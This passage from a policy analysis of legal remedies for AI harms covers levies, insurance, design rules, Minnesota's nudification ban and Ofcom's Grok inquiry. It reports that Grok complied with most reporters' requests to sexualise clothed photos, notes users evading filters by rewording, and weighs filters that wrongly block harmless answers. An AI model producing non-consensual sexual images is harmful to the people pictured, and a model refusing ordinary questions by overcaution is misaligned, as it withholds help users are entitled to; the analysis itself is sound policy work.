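Suppose first that the fund charges every company a flat 2 cents a use. The fix that prevents 90 per cent of the harm costs $260 million a year, or half a cent a use. A company that makes the fix still pays the 2 cents, so its cost rises to 2.5 cents a use. The levy gives the company a reason to reduce the number of uses but not to make each use safer. The vaccine tax has the same weakness, although regulators must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it.

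The alternative is to charge each company for its own failures. If r is the measured rate of failure and h the average loss, the levy on each use is:

levy = r × h

| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per year | 520,000 | 52,000 |
| Cost per use under a flat levy | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Cost per use under a levy tied to failures | 2.0 cents | 0.7 cents |

Under the second levy, the fix saves the company $676 million a year. Even New Zealand's maximum discount of 50 per cent would be enough, since it would save $520 million. But a company that had already earned the full discount would gain nothing from further improvements.

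A fund could also reset a flat levy each year to match its spending across the whole industry. A company with a quarter of the industry's uses would then receive a quarter of the saving from its own fix, and its competitors would receive the rest. The company's share would be $234 million, which is less than the fix costs. It would need a market share of about 28 per cent to break even.

The levy must depend on failures rather than claims. If only a tenth of victims claimed, the fix would lower a claims-based levy by only $94 million, and the company would again leave it out. An independent auditor could estimate the failure rate from a random sample of uses. If one use in 100,000 failed, the auditor would need a sample of about 38 million to estimate the rate to within 10 per cent. No staff could read that many conversations, so software would have to pick out the suspicious ones, and people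 would have to check those and some of the rest.

The cost of administration could vary widely. At the UN Compensation Commission's $159 a claim, it would add 0.16 cents to the levy. If legal fees were proportionally as high as the vaccine programme's were in fiscal 2025, the levy would rise by 0.9 cents.

### Proposals for AI funds

In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, published one of the most developed no-fault plans, for self-driving cars. Manufacturers would finance a fund that paid for every bodily injury arising from the cars' operation, and victims could no longer sue them for those injuries. The plan avoids arguments about whether the software was defective, but a car crash is much easier to recognise than an injury from a chatbot.

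Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi proposed a broader system of "AI guarantee schemes" in 2020, modelled on financial regulation. The AI industry would at least partly fund the schemes, which would compensate victims for harms, especially unforeseeable ones, for which they could rarely win damages in court. This would protect people whom negligence law leaves out, though disputes over whether a harm was unforeseeable could be as common as disputes over whether someone was negligent.

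The European Parliament preferred compulsory insurance to a public fund. In 2020 it asked for a law, which never passed, that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury, and required them to carry insurance. It rejected a publicly financed EU fund to fill gaps in that insurance.

Cristian Trout's 2024 proposal covers catastrophes too large to insure. AI developers would have to buy coverage from the government, with fees based on how dangerous their systems are. The government would estimate that danger by surveying experts, including the developers, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. For high-volume harms, an auditor could measure the failure rate directly, which should be more reliable than asking for opinions.

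The American nuclear industry has a pool for large accidents. If an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, every reactor operator must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This gives operators a reason to watch one another. But a pool for everyday AI failures would make careful companies pay for careless ones, as the flat levy would.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) examines vaccine and nuclear compensation schemes as models for AI harms that cross borders. She asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. She proposes no particular fund, because countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on one. A levy on AI companies would address her objection to using taxpayers' money, and a single country could impose it on AI services used there.

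### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance works only if somebody will sell it, and since 2025 many insurers have been moving to exclude AI claims. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion of claims arising from almost any use of AI for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies from January 2026. These can remove cover for bodily injury and for defamation or invasion of privacy, which include much of the harm from chatbots and sexualised images.

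The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one supplier that caused 10,000 losses at once.

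Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million this year. If the risks are independent, it will pay about $100 million, give or take $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and any failure hits them all at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which is 100 times what it collects in premiums in a year.

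Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy in 2025 from the start-up Armilla that covers claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy could pay, for instance, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. It would do less for people harmed by the 5 per cent of answers that were expected to be wrong from the start.

A failure that happens 10,000 times every week is a running cost rather than a risk, so an insurer would charge the company the full expected cost plus a margin. Insurance is more useful to a small firm that might suffer one ruinous claim. It could also improve safety if insurers demanded audits before covering a system.

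### What counts as an AI injury?

A table needs recognisable injuries and a plausible time limit, and psychological harm from chatbots has neither. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization, and roughly a seventh of humanity uses ChatGPT every week. If its users die by suicide at the average rate, about 100,000 of them die that way each year, even if ChatGPT has no effect. A fund that presumed causation from recent use alone would owe about $25 billion a year at the vaccine programme's $250,000 a death, mostly for deaths that the chatbot did not cause.

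The table could instead depend on what the chatbot wrote, as in the rule suggested earlier for a claims facility. That would exclude most coincidental cases, but someone would have to read the conversations, which would make the fund much slower. New Zealand avoids part of the problem by covering mental injury mainly after a physical injury, a sexual crime or a traumatic event at work. Under such a rule, the fund would normally pay nothing for psychosis after months of conversation with a chatbot.

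Sexualised images would fit a table better. The log can prove that the service made the picture, so causation would not involve a medical dispute, and a fixed sum could compensate for the humiliation without evidence of lost income. Identity and consent would be as hard to establish as in a claims facility. A fund could handle biased hiring much as a facility would. Wrong answers about refunds are better left to automatic payment.

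### Harm from models that nobody runs

When someone makes a sexual deepfake with a freely downloaded model on their own computer, no company counts the uses or pays a levy. Britain has a comparable problem with uninsured drivers. The Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates their victims with money from all motor insurers, so careful drivers pay slightly higher premiums.

An AI fund could do the same, but the extra charge might be large. If free models caused 40 per cent of the harm, companies that run their own services would pay $1.67 for each dollar of harm they caused. Some might then release their models for download to escape the levy. Charging the developer at release would close that loophole, but the developer could not know how many people would use the model or for what.

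### What if the fund protects the company too well?

Under a flat levy and a ban on lawsuits, a company could ignore a known fault and pay no more than its competitors. The public would also lose access to the internal documents that lawsuits bring out. Leaving victims free to sue avoids this, but companies then get less protection in return for the levy. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that in one vaccine case, the chief special master found that a single lawyer had filed and withdrawn about 320 petitions, many over Merck's HPV vaccine, Gardasil, so that clients could sue.

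As a compromise, the fund could pay victims promptly and then sue the company if there were signs that the company had known of the fault or hidden failures from the auditor. The fund could combine thousands of payments in one case, so it could afford the lawyers and experts that a person with a $2,000 loss could not. The company would also have to hand over its test results in the lawsuit.

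## Can design rules prevent the harms beforehand?

A no-fault fund, like a lawsuit, pays people only after they have been harmed. An ex ante rule applies before the harm. The most direct kind is a design mandate, which specifies how a company must build a product or what the product must be unable to do. One change to a model can prevent a huge number of claims. If Grok had been built to block requests to undress real people, nobody would have needed to trace the women in its pictures or ask whether each had consented.

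The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts the testimony of three women who told a Minnesota legislative committee in February 2026 that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make sexual pictures of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt, partly because she was helping to identify and warn the others. A program that refused his requests would have protected all of these women, who might have recovered nothing from more than 80 lawsuits against one man.

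In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out that prevention requires developers to spend money first, while a remedy after the event leaves the initial burden on victims. They consider prevention most valuable when a harm happens fast or is hard to reverse, a description that fits the harm from a sexualised picture well. But legislators have to foresee the harm, and a rule for a technology with so many uses can easily forbid too much.

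### What car safety standards achieved

American car safety is the best long-run evidence on design rules. In 1966 Congress ordered federal safety standards for new cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets. Earlier that year, a federal appeals court had ruled that a carmaker had no duty to make its cars safe in a crash, so victims could expect little from lawsuits. The new standards required seat belts, steering columns that give way in a crash, stronger door locks and, much later, airbags.

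NHTSA's statistician Charles Kahane estimated in 2015 that safety technologies of this kind had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The yearly number rose from 115 to 27,621 as safer cars replaced older ones. His total includes lives saved by technologies that carmakers installed before any standard required them, so only part of it can be attributed to the rules. Seat belts also protect only the people who wear them, and many Americans began to do so only after states started fining those who didn't.

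Despite this record, the agency soon stopped writing ambitious standards. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw, who also wrote the study of Social Security, and the lawyer David Harfst, describes how it retreated to recalls. In 1972 an appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and other automatic protection because the agency had described the test dummy too vaguely. Two years later, Congress stopped the agency from requiring a device drivers hated, which kept a car from starting until people buckled up. In 1978 another court threw out much of a standard for lorry brakes. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only with the 1998 models, almost three decades after the agency first proposed requiring them.

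Courts accepted recalls much more readily. Mashaw and Harfst explain this by the legal culture: a recall resembles a lawsuit, since a product has failed and its maker has to put it right. They saw little sign that recalls had made the roads much safer. Owners have to bring their cars in, and the government estimated in 2011 that about a third had not done so after 18 months. An AI company can replace a model on its own servers for everybody overnight, so its recalls would work far better, but they would still begin only after someone noticed that something had gone wrong. General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first found the fault, and its compensation fund accepted 124 death claims.

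### Ban, safeguard, failure rate or report

Legislators can forbid a function, such as undressing people in photographs. An inspector can check compliance by sending the program a few requests. But a ban also stops any legitimate use of the function, so it is the option most likely to conflict with the constitutional right to free speech.

Another option is to require a safeguard, such as having chatbots refer suicidal users to a crisis line. This leaves the function available, but a company can comply even if its safeguard hardly works.

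A rule can instead set a maximum failure rate and let the company decide how to meet it. Many car standards work this way, by limiting the forces on a dummy in a test crash. Agreeing on the test is the difficult part. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that the test is obvious for a program built for one task. Developers hold back some data with known outcomes and count how often the program gets them right, and anyone with the same data can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task, and the standard tests of its abilities often look little like what people use it for. Legislators who regulate the model itself tend to fall back on its size or the computing power behind it, which are easy to measure but give little information about any particular harm.

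Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rules for uses rather than models. Under that approach, a rule could realistically set a failure rate for hiring software or for a narrow failure of a general model, such as digitally undressing a real person or giving a wrong refund deadline, but not for a chatbot's overall safety.

The mildest option is to require testing and reporting. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit comparing the tools' results for men and women and for different races, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. Outsiders could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and employers can partly decide whether the law covers them.

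### Minnesota bans a function

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology is the strictest AI rule of this kind in the United States. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the ban as part of a shift from punishing users to restricting tools, and reports that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services.

The act, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" an identifiable person, which means making a realistic picture of an intimate part that the original picture did not show. Minnesota's criminal code counts the inner thigh, buttocks and breast as intimate parts, so the ban probably covers many of the swimsuit and costume pictures that fall outside the Take It Down Act. Minnesota's act exempts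 software that requires real technical or artistic skill from the user, which should protect ordinary photo editors.

The person pictured can sue for up to three times her loss, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. That money goes to an account for victims of crime, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026).

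The act contains no exception for consent, and liability under it does not depend on what the company knew or how hard it tried. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called this "basically strict liability". The act removes the question that makes claims over Grok's pictures so slow to decide, but it also forbids pictures that people make of themselves and like.

xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state may stop people from distributing AI nudes of others without their consent, according to Fortune (2026), but objected that the law goes much further and offers no protection to a company that makes a good-faith effort to prevent such pictures. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) gives some of its examples, which include shirtless men, harmless swimwear and a satirical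 picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. xAI also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 forbidden pictures could owe $50 billion. A court could order much less, since $500,000 is a maximum, but even a hundredth of it would come to $500 million. A company facing such sums has good reason to block far more than the law requires.

People with no sympathy for Musk also support the free-speech objection. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that Minnesota's legislators ignored guidance from the state's own Supreme Court, which had shown them how to write such a law when it upheld the state's ban on sharing intimate images without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one. Curl and Rozenshtein note that courts have blocked laws against election deepfakes in California and Hawaii because the laws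 could discourage parody and satire.

Minnesota replies that any right to free speech here belongs to Grok's users, not xAI, and that the company could avoid the penalties by adjusting its tool. The first point is unsettled, and it would not help the state much if courts let a company defend its users' rights. Limiting the law to images made without the person's consent would answer much of the objection, but an uploaded photograph does not show whether the person in it consented. The company would have to check, perhaps by asking for a live selfie that matches the face in the photograph before editing anyone's body.

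On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, remarking that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He refused again in September because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the law stayed in force (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

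The ban was therefore enforceable for two months. xAI had told the court that it would have to restrict Grok's image editing, but two days after the law took effect, Techdirt found no announcement of any change. No one knows whether the law prevented any pictures during those two months.

### Rules for chatbots and labels

California requires safeguards through its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can serve as friends or partners. The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for directing users to crisis helplines (Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. From July 2027,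 it must report yearly on these procedures, without any personal information, to the state's suicide-prevention office, which will publish the data (Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025)).

Under SB 243, someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the injury must be "a result of a violation" (LegiScan's *Bill Text*). A bereaved family therefore still has to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the death, which is also the hardest part of an ordinary lawsuit.

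On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm. He feared the bill would amount to a ban on children's use of such products. Just over two weeks later, Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chat for minors.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and has required anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is one. Developers must also put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate, with extra time for systems already on the market. Labels help against deception, but they do not make a woman shown in a deepfake any less exposed.

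In May 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to add nudification to the practices that the Act bans. The ban covers systems built to make intimate images of people without their consent or to make child abuse material. It also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images, so a general image generator with good safeguards remains legal. xAI says Minnesota left out this kind of protection for companies that take precautions, although the EU's version will lead to arguments over which measures are reasonable. The same deal postponed the Act's main duties for hiring software, including risk management and human oversight, from August 2026 to December 2027.

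The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Congress in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for under-18s and make companies verify users' ages. The AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would strengthen liability rather than dictating design, by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue over defective ones.

| Rule | Maximum penalty or minimum damages | Who can enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
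|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's nudification ban | $500,000 per use, plus damages | The attorney general and people pictured | On hold during xAI's appeal |
| California's SB 243 | At least $1,000 per violation | People injured by a violation | In force |
| EU labelling duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | National authorities | In force since August |
| EU nudification ban | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | National authorities | Compliance date of 2 December |
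| GUARD Act | $100,000 per violation | Attorneys general | Pending |

The EU fines are whichever of the two amounts is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

### Do the safeguards work?

OpenAI's figures suggest that a safeguard can prevent a good deal of harm. Its 2025 update cut bad replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent in live use, and cut failures on its difficult test conversations by 61 per cent. But OpenAI built the model, wrote the standard and ran the test. It also reported that clinicians who graded such replies agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If a law set a maximum failure rate for these conversations, a company could pass or fail depending on who graded the replies.

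Outsiders who tested Grok got much worse results. Reuters found that it still made sexualised pictures after xAI's restrictions, even when users wrote that the person had not consented (recounted in The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, October 2026). Nine reporters sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) at the end of the month. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance.

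When the reporters sent the same or similar requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused. xAI's competitors had evidently found a way to make their models refuse such requests. A regulator could use their example when deciding what to require, and a claimant who has to name a safer design could point to it.

xAI says that Grok now has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users who it says got around them. It also reports that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, which led to at least 244 arrests. These figures concern child-exploitation images, and they show how often xAI caught someone rather than how often Grok refused.

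A safeguard that works well on one request may also fail against a persistent user. If each new wording has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Filters work better against accidental harm, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose, because the user isn't trying to defeat them.

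### A million harmless answers

Filters miss some harmful outputs and block some harmless ones. Suppose a system produces 1 billion outputs a week, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks 90 per cent of the harmful outputs and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each week it blocks 9,000 harmful outputs and about 1 million harmless ones, or about 111 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

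Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a wrongful block costs. If N is the number of outputs, H the number that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, L the loss from each, f the share of harmless outputs it blocks and b the cost of each wrongful block, the filter does more good than harm when:

c × H × L > f × (N − H) × b

In the running example, each harm costs $2,000, so the filter prevents $18 million of losses a week. If it costs $5 million to run, it is worth having as long as a wrongful block costs less than about $13 on average. Someone who has to rephrase a question loses a few seconds, but a nurse who cannot get an answer about an overdose, or a suicidal teenager who gets a refusal instead of help, may lose much more. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that strict rules could make models too cautious to discuss sensitive subjects at all.

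Applying the filter only where harm is likely would greatly reduce the number of harmless pictures it blocks. If all 10,000 harmful outputs were among 10 million edits of photographs of people, the company could check only those edits. The filter would still stop 9,000 harmful pictures but would wrongly block only about 10,000 harmless ones.

### Ignorant regulators, old rules and free models

One of Shavell's arguments for liability was that companies usually know more about their risks than regulators do. A maximum failure rate partly addresses this, because the regulator sets the result and the company chooses the method. A regulator can also require safeguards that other companies already use. In a 2017 article, Mashaw and Harfst observed that NHTSA had come to require mostly technologies that carmakers were already adopting. Such a rule needs no special foresight, and it would have been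 enough in the case of Grok, whose competitors already refused the same requests. It brings the worst companies up to the level of the rest but gives the best ones no reason to improve.

Rules also go out of date. For years, European drivers had headlights that dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle an oncoming car. American regulators didn't allow them until 2022 because the old standard assumed a separate high and low beam. AI changes much faster than headlights, so a rule that prescribes a particular filter could be obsolete within a year, whereas a ban on undressing real people in images doesn't depend on how the software works. Legislators could also give technical requirements an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping them.

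Freely downloadable models are harder to control. Minnesota's ban applies to whoever owns or controls the software, but an anonymous programmer who strips the safeguards from a model and shares it may be impossible to find. But many people use websites to make fake nudes. According to evidence in Minnesota's brief, 16 "nudify" websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Many such sites operate from abroad, but they need payment companies, advertisers and web hosts, which regulators can often reach. A rule that stops people who wouldn't bother to install a model could prevent a lot of harm, even if it doesn't stop the most determined.

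### Ofcom's eleven months

Regulators can be as slow as courts. Ofcom contacted X about Grok's pictures on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions a welcome development but kept the case open.

In February Ofcom said it could not investigate how Grok's separate app creates illegal images. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act of 2023 with social networks and search engines in mind. The Act mainly covers pornography and material that users share with each other or find through a search, and it generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user in private.

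On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom found some accounts without a completed age check could still reach pornography on X, and that X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it. By early December Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. If it does, it must let X reply before making a final decision or imposing a fine. The California class action against xAI, filed 11 days after Ofcom opened its case, had not produced a ruling on liability either.

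Part of the delay comes from the kind of rule Ofcom enforces. X has to take "proportionate measures" against illegal content, so Ofcom must collect evidence about what X knew and did and judge whether X did enough, much as a court does in a negligence case. Checking compliance with a plain ban on undressing real people would take far less time, as the Reuters reporters showed with 98 requests. But Ofcom's eventual decision would apply to how X treats all its British users.

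### Should compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

A company that has paid for a required safeguard may object to also having to defend it before a jury. American car law has sometimes shielded companies from such suits and sometimes allowed them. Congress provided in 1966 that meeting a safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from ordinary liability. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a suit over a 1987 car without a driver's airbag, because the regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a seat with only a lap belt. The regulator had permitted such belts mainly because the alternative seemed too expensive, and had no wider reason for leaving carmakers the choice.

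The same distinction would suit AI. Suppose a regulator considers a stricter filter and rejects it because it would block too many harmless answers. That decision should normally stand even if a jury would later punish a company for not using the filter, because the jury hears from one victim but not from the million people whose answers the filter would have blocked. If the regulator only set a minimum, meeting it does not show that a company took enough care. SB 243 follows the second approach. Skadden notes that its duties add to those under other laws, so a chatbot company with a perfect crisis procedure can still be sued over a death.

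As a compromise, Texas law presumes that the maker of a product, whatever its type, is not liable if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the risk. The injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld important information from the regulator. Michigan went further in 1995 and protected drug companies from almost any suit over an approved drug, but it repealed that protection in 2023.

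For AI companies, the exception for withheld information would matter most, because regulators will depend on the companies' own tests and logs. How much the public gives up by shielding companies from suits also depends on the harm. Hardly anyone sues over a missed refund, so legislators could offer protection from such suits in exchange for a strict, audited limit on the failure rate, and the public would lose very little. The public would lose much more if companies were protected from suits over suicides, because those suits are the most likely to reveal a company's internal warnings.
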